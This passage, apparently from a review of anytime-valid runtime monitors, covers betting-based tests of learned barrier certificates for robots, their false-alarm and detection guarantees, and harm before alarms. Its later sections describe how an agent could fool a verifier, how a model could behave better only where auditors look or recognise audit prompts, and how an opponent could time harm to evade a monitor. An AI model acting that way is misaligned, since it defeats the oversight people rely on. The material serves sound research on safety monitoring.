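For robots and other physical systems, a test can check a safety argument while the system is moving. One such argument uses a barrier certificate, which assigns a nonnegative number B to every state, with B at least 1 in all unsafe states. If B never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. Engineers often train a neural network to produce B, so this requirement may fail in states that the training data didn't cover, or after operating conditions change.

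*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the barrier certificate B does not rise on average, given the past. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λΔB, where ΔB is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet. The betting rule raises λ when recent changes have been upward and sets it to zero when they have been downward.

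Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points, with α = 0.05. In one system with a valid certificate, the highest false alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9%. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% and 79% of starting points. With a simpler monitor, which sounds the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value, the figures were 18% and 24%.

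### What would change if these systems reacted

The toxic models, clinical errors and failing runs in these experiments did not depend on the bets. Some of the guarantees would hold even if they had, because a bet that is fair given the past remains fair when the system adapts. The table shows whether each test's guarantee would still hold.

| Test | False alarms if the system reacts | Detection if the system reacts |
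|---|---|---|
| Singh, mixture | Bounded if the chance of a violation, given the past, stays within the limit | Excess violations bounded |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Bounded if play in every round, given the past, is an equilibrium | No guarantee |
| Richter and colleagues | Bounded if the two versions' scores, given the past, stay within the tolerance | No guarantee |
| Zhou and colleagues | Bounded if every large enough group, given the past, stays above the threshold | No guarantee |
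| Sadhuka and colleagues | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Cao and colleagues | Bounded if B, given the past, does not rise on average | No guarantee |

E-valuator is the exception on false alarms because its threshold comes from past runs instead of from fair odds. It assumes that future successful runs will produce scores like those of past successful runs. Suppose an agent starts trying several approaches before settling on one, and the verifier gives low scores to the abandoned attempts. The agent may succeed as often as before, yet trigger many more false alarms. An ordinary update could cause this even if the agent doesn't know about the test. An agent that did know about it could also make failing runs look successful to the verifier.

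In the other tests without an informed opponent, the main risk is that a model that reacts to the test will escape detection. A model that notices which category an auditor is concentrating on could take more care there and less elsewhere. A model that recognises the prompts of a behavioural audit could answer them as its earlier version would. None of the experiments measured how often a test would miss such a model.

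### Harm before the alarm

A betting monitor responds only to violations or other warning signs that have already occurred. In Singh's live trial, the first violation could raise the monitor's wealth to at most about 10, half the level needed to trigger the alarm.

In short deployments, most of the harm can happen before the alarm. Singh also applied both monitors to recordings of earlier runs, where the controller could not respond to the monitors. In runs of four tasks that averaged 2.00 violations, either monitor would have reduced the average to 1.56. In one set of runs of eight tasks, the fixed bet would have reduced the average from 1.72 to 1.54, and the mixture would have reduced it to 1.58.

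A monitor can act sooner if it bets on warning signs that precede the harm, as Cao and colleagues do with the barrier. They tested this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a learned policy, using 180 runs with faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 runs without intervention, and in 19 when the alarm was used to stop it.

Stopping protected the workspace but did not restore the robot's ability to work, as completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. After engineers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands, the robot completed 101 tasks and left the workspace only once.

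This result also depended on using a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although no run without a fault set off the alarm. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

Even with the lower threshold, the monitor could not catch some faults in time, because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The faults were fixed in advance and did not depend on the wealth. An opponent that reacted to the wealth could wait until it was low before taking a harmful action.
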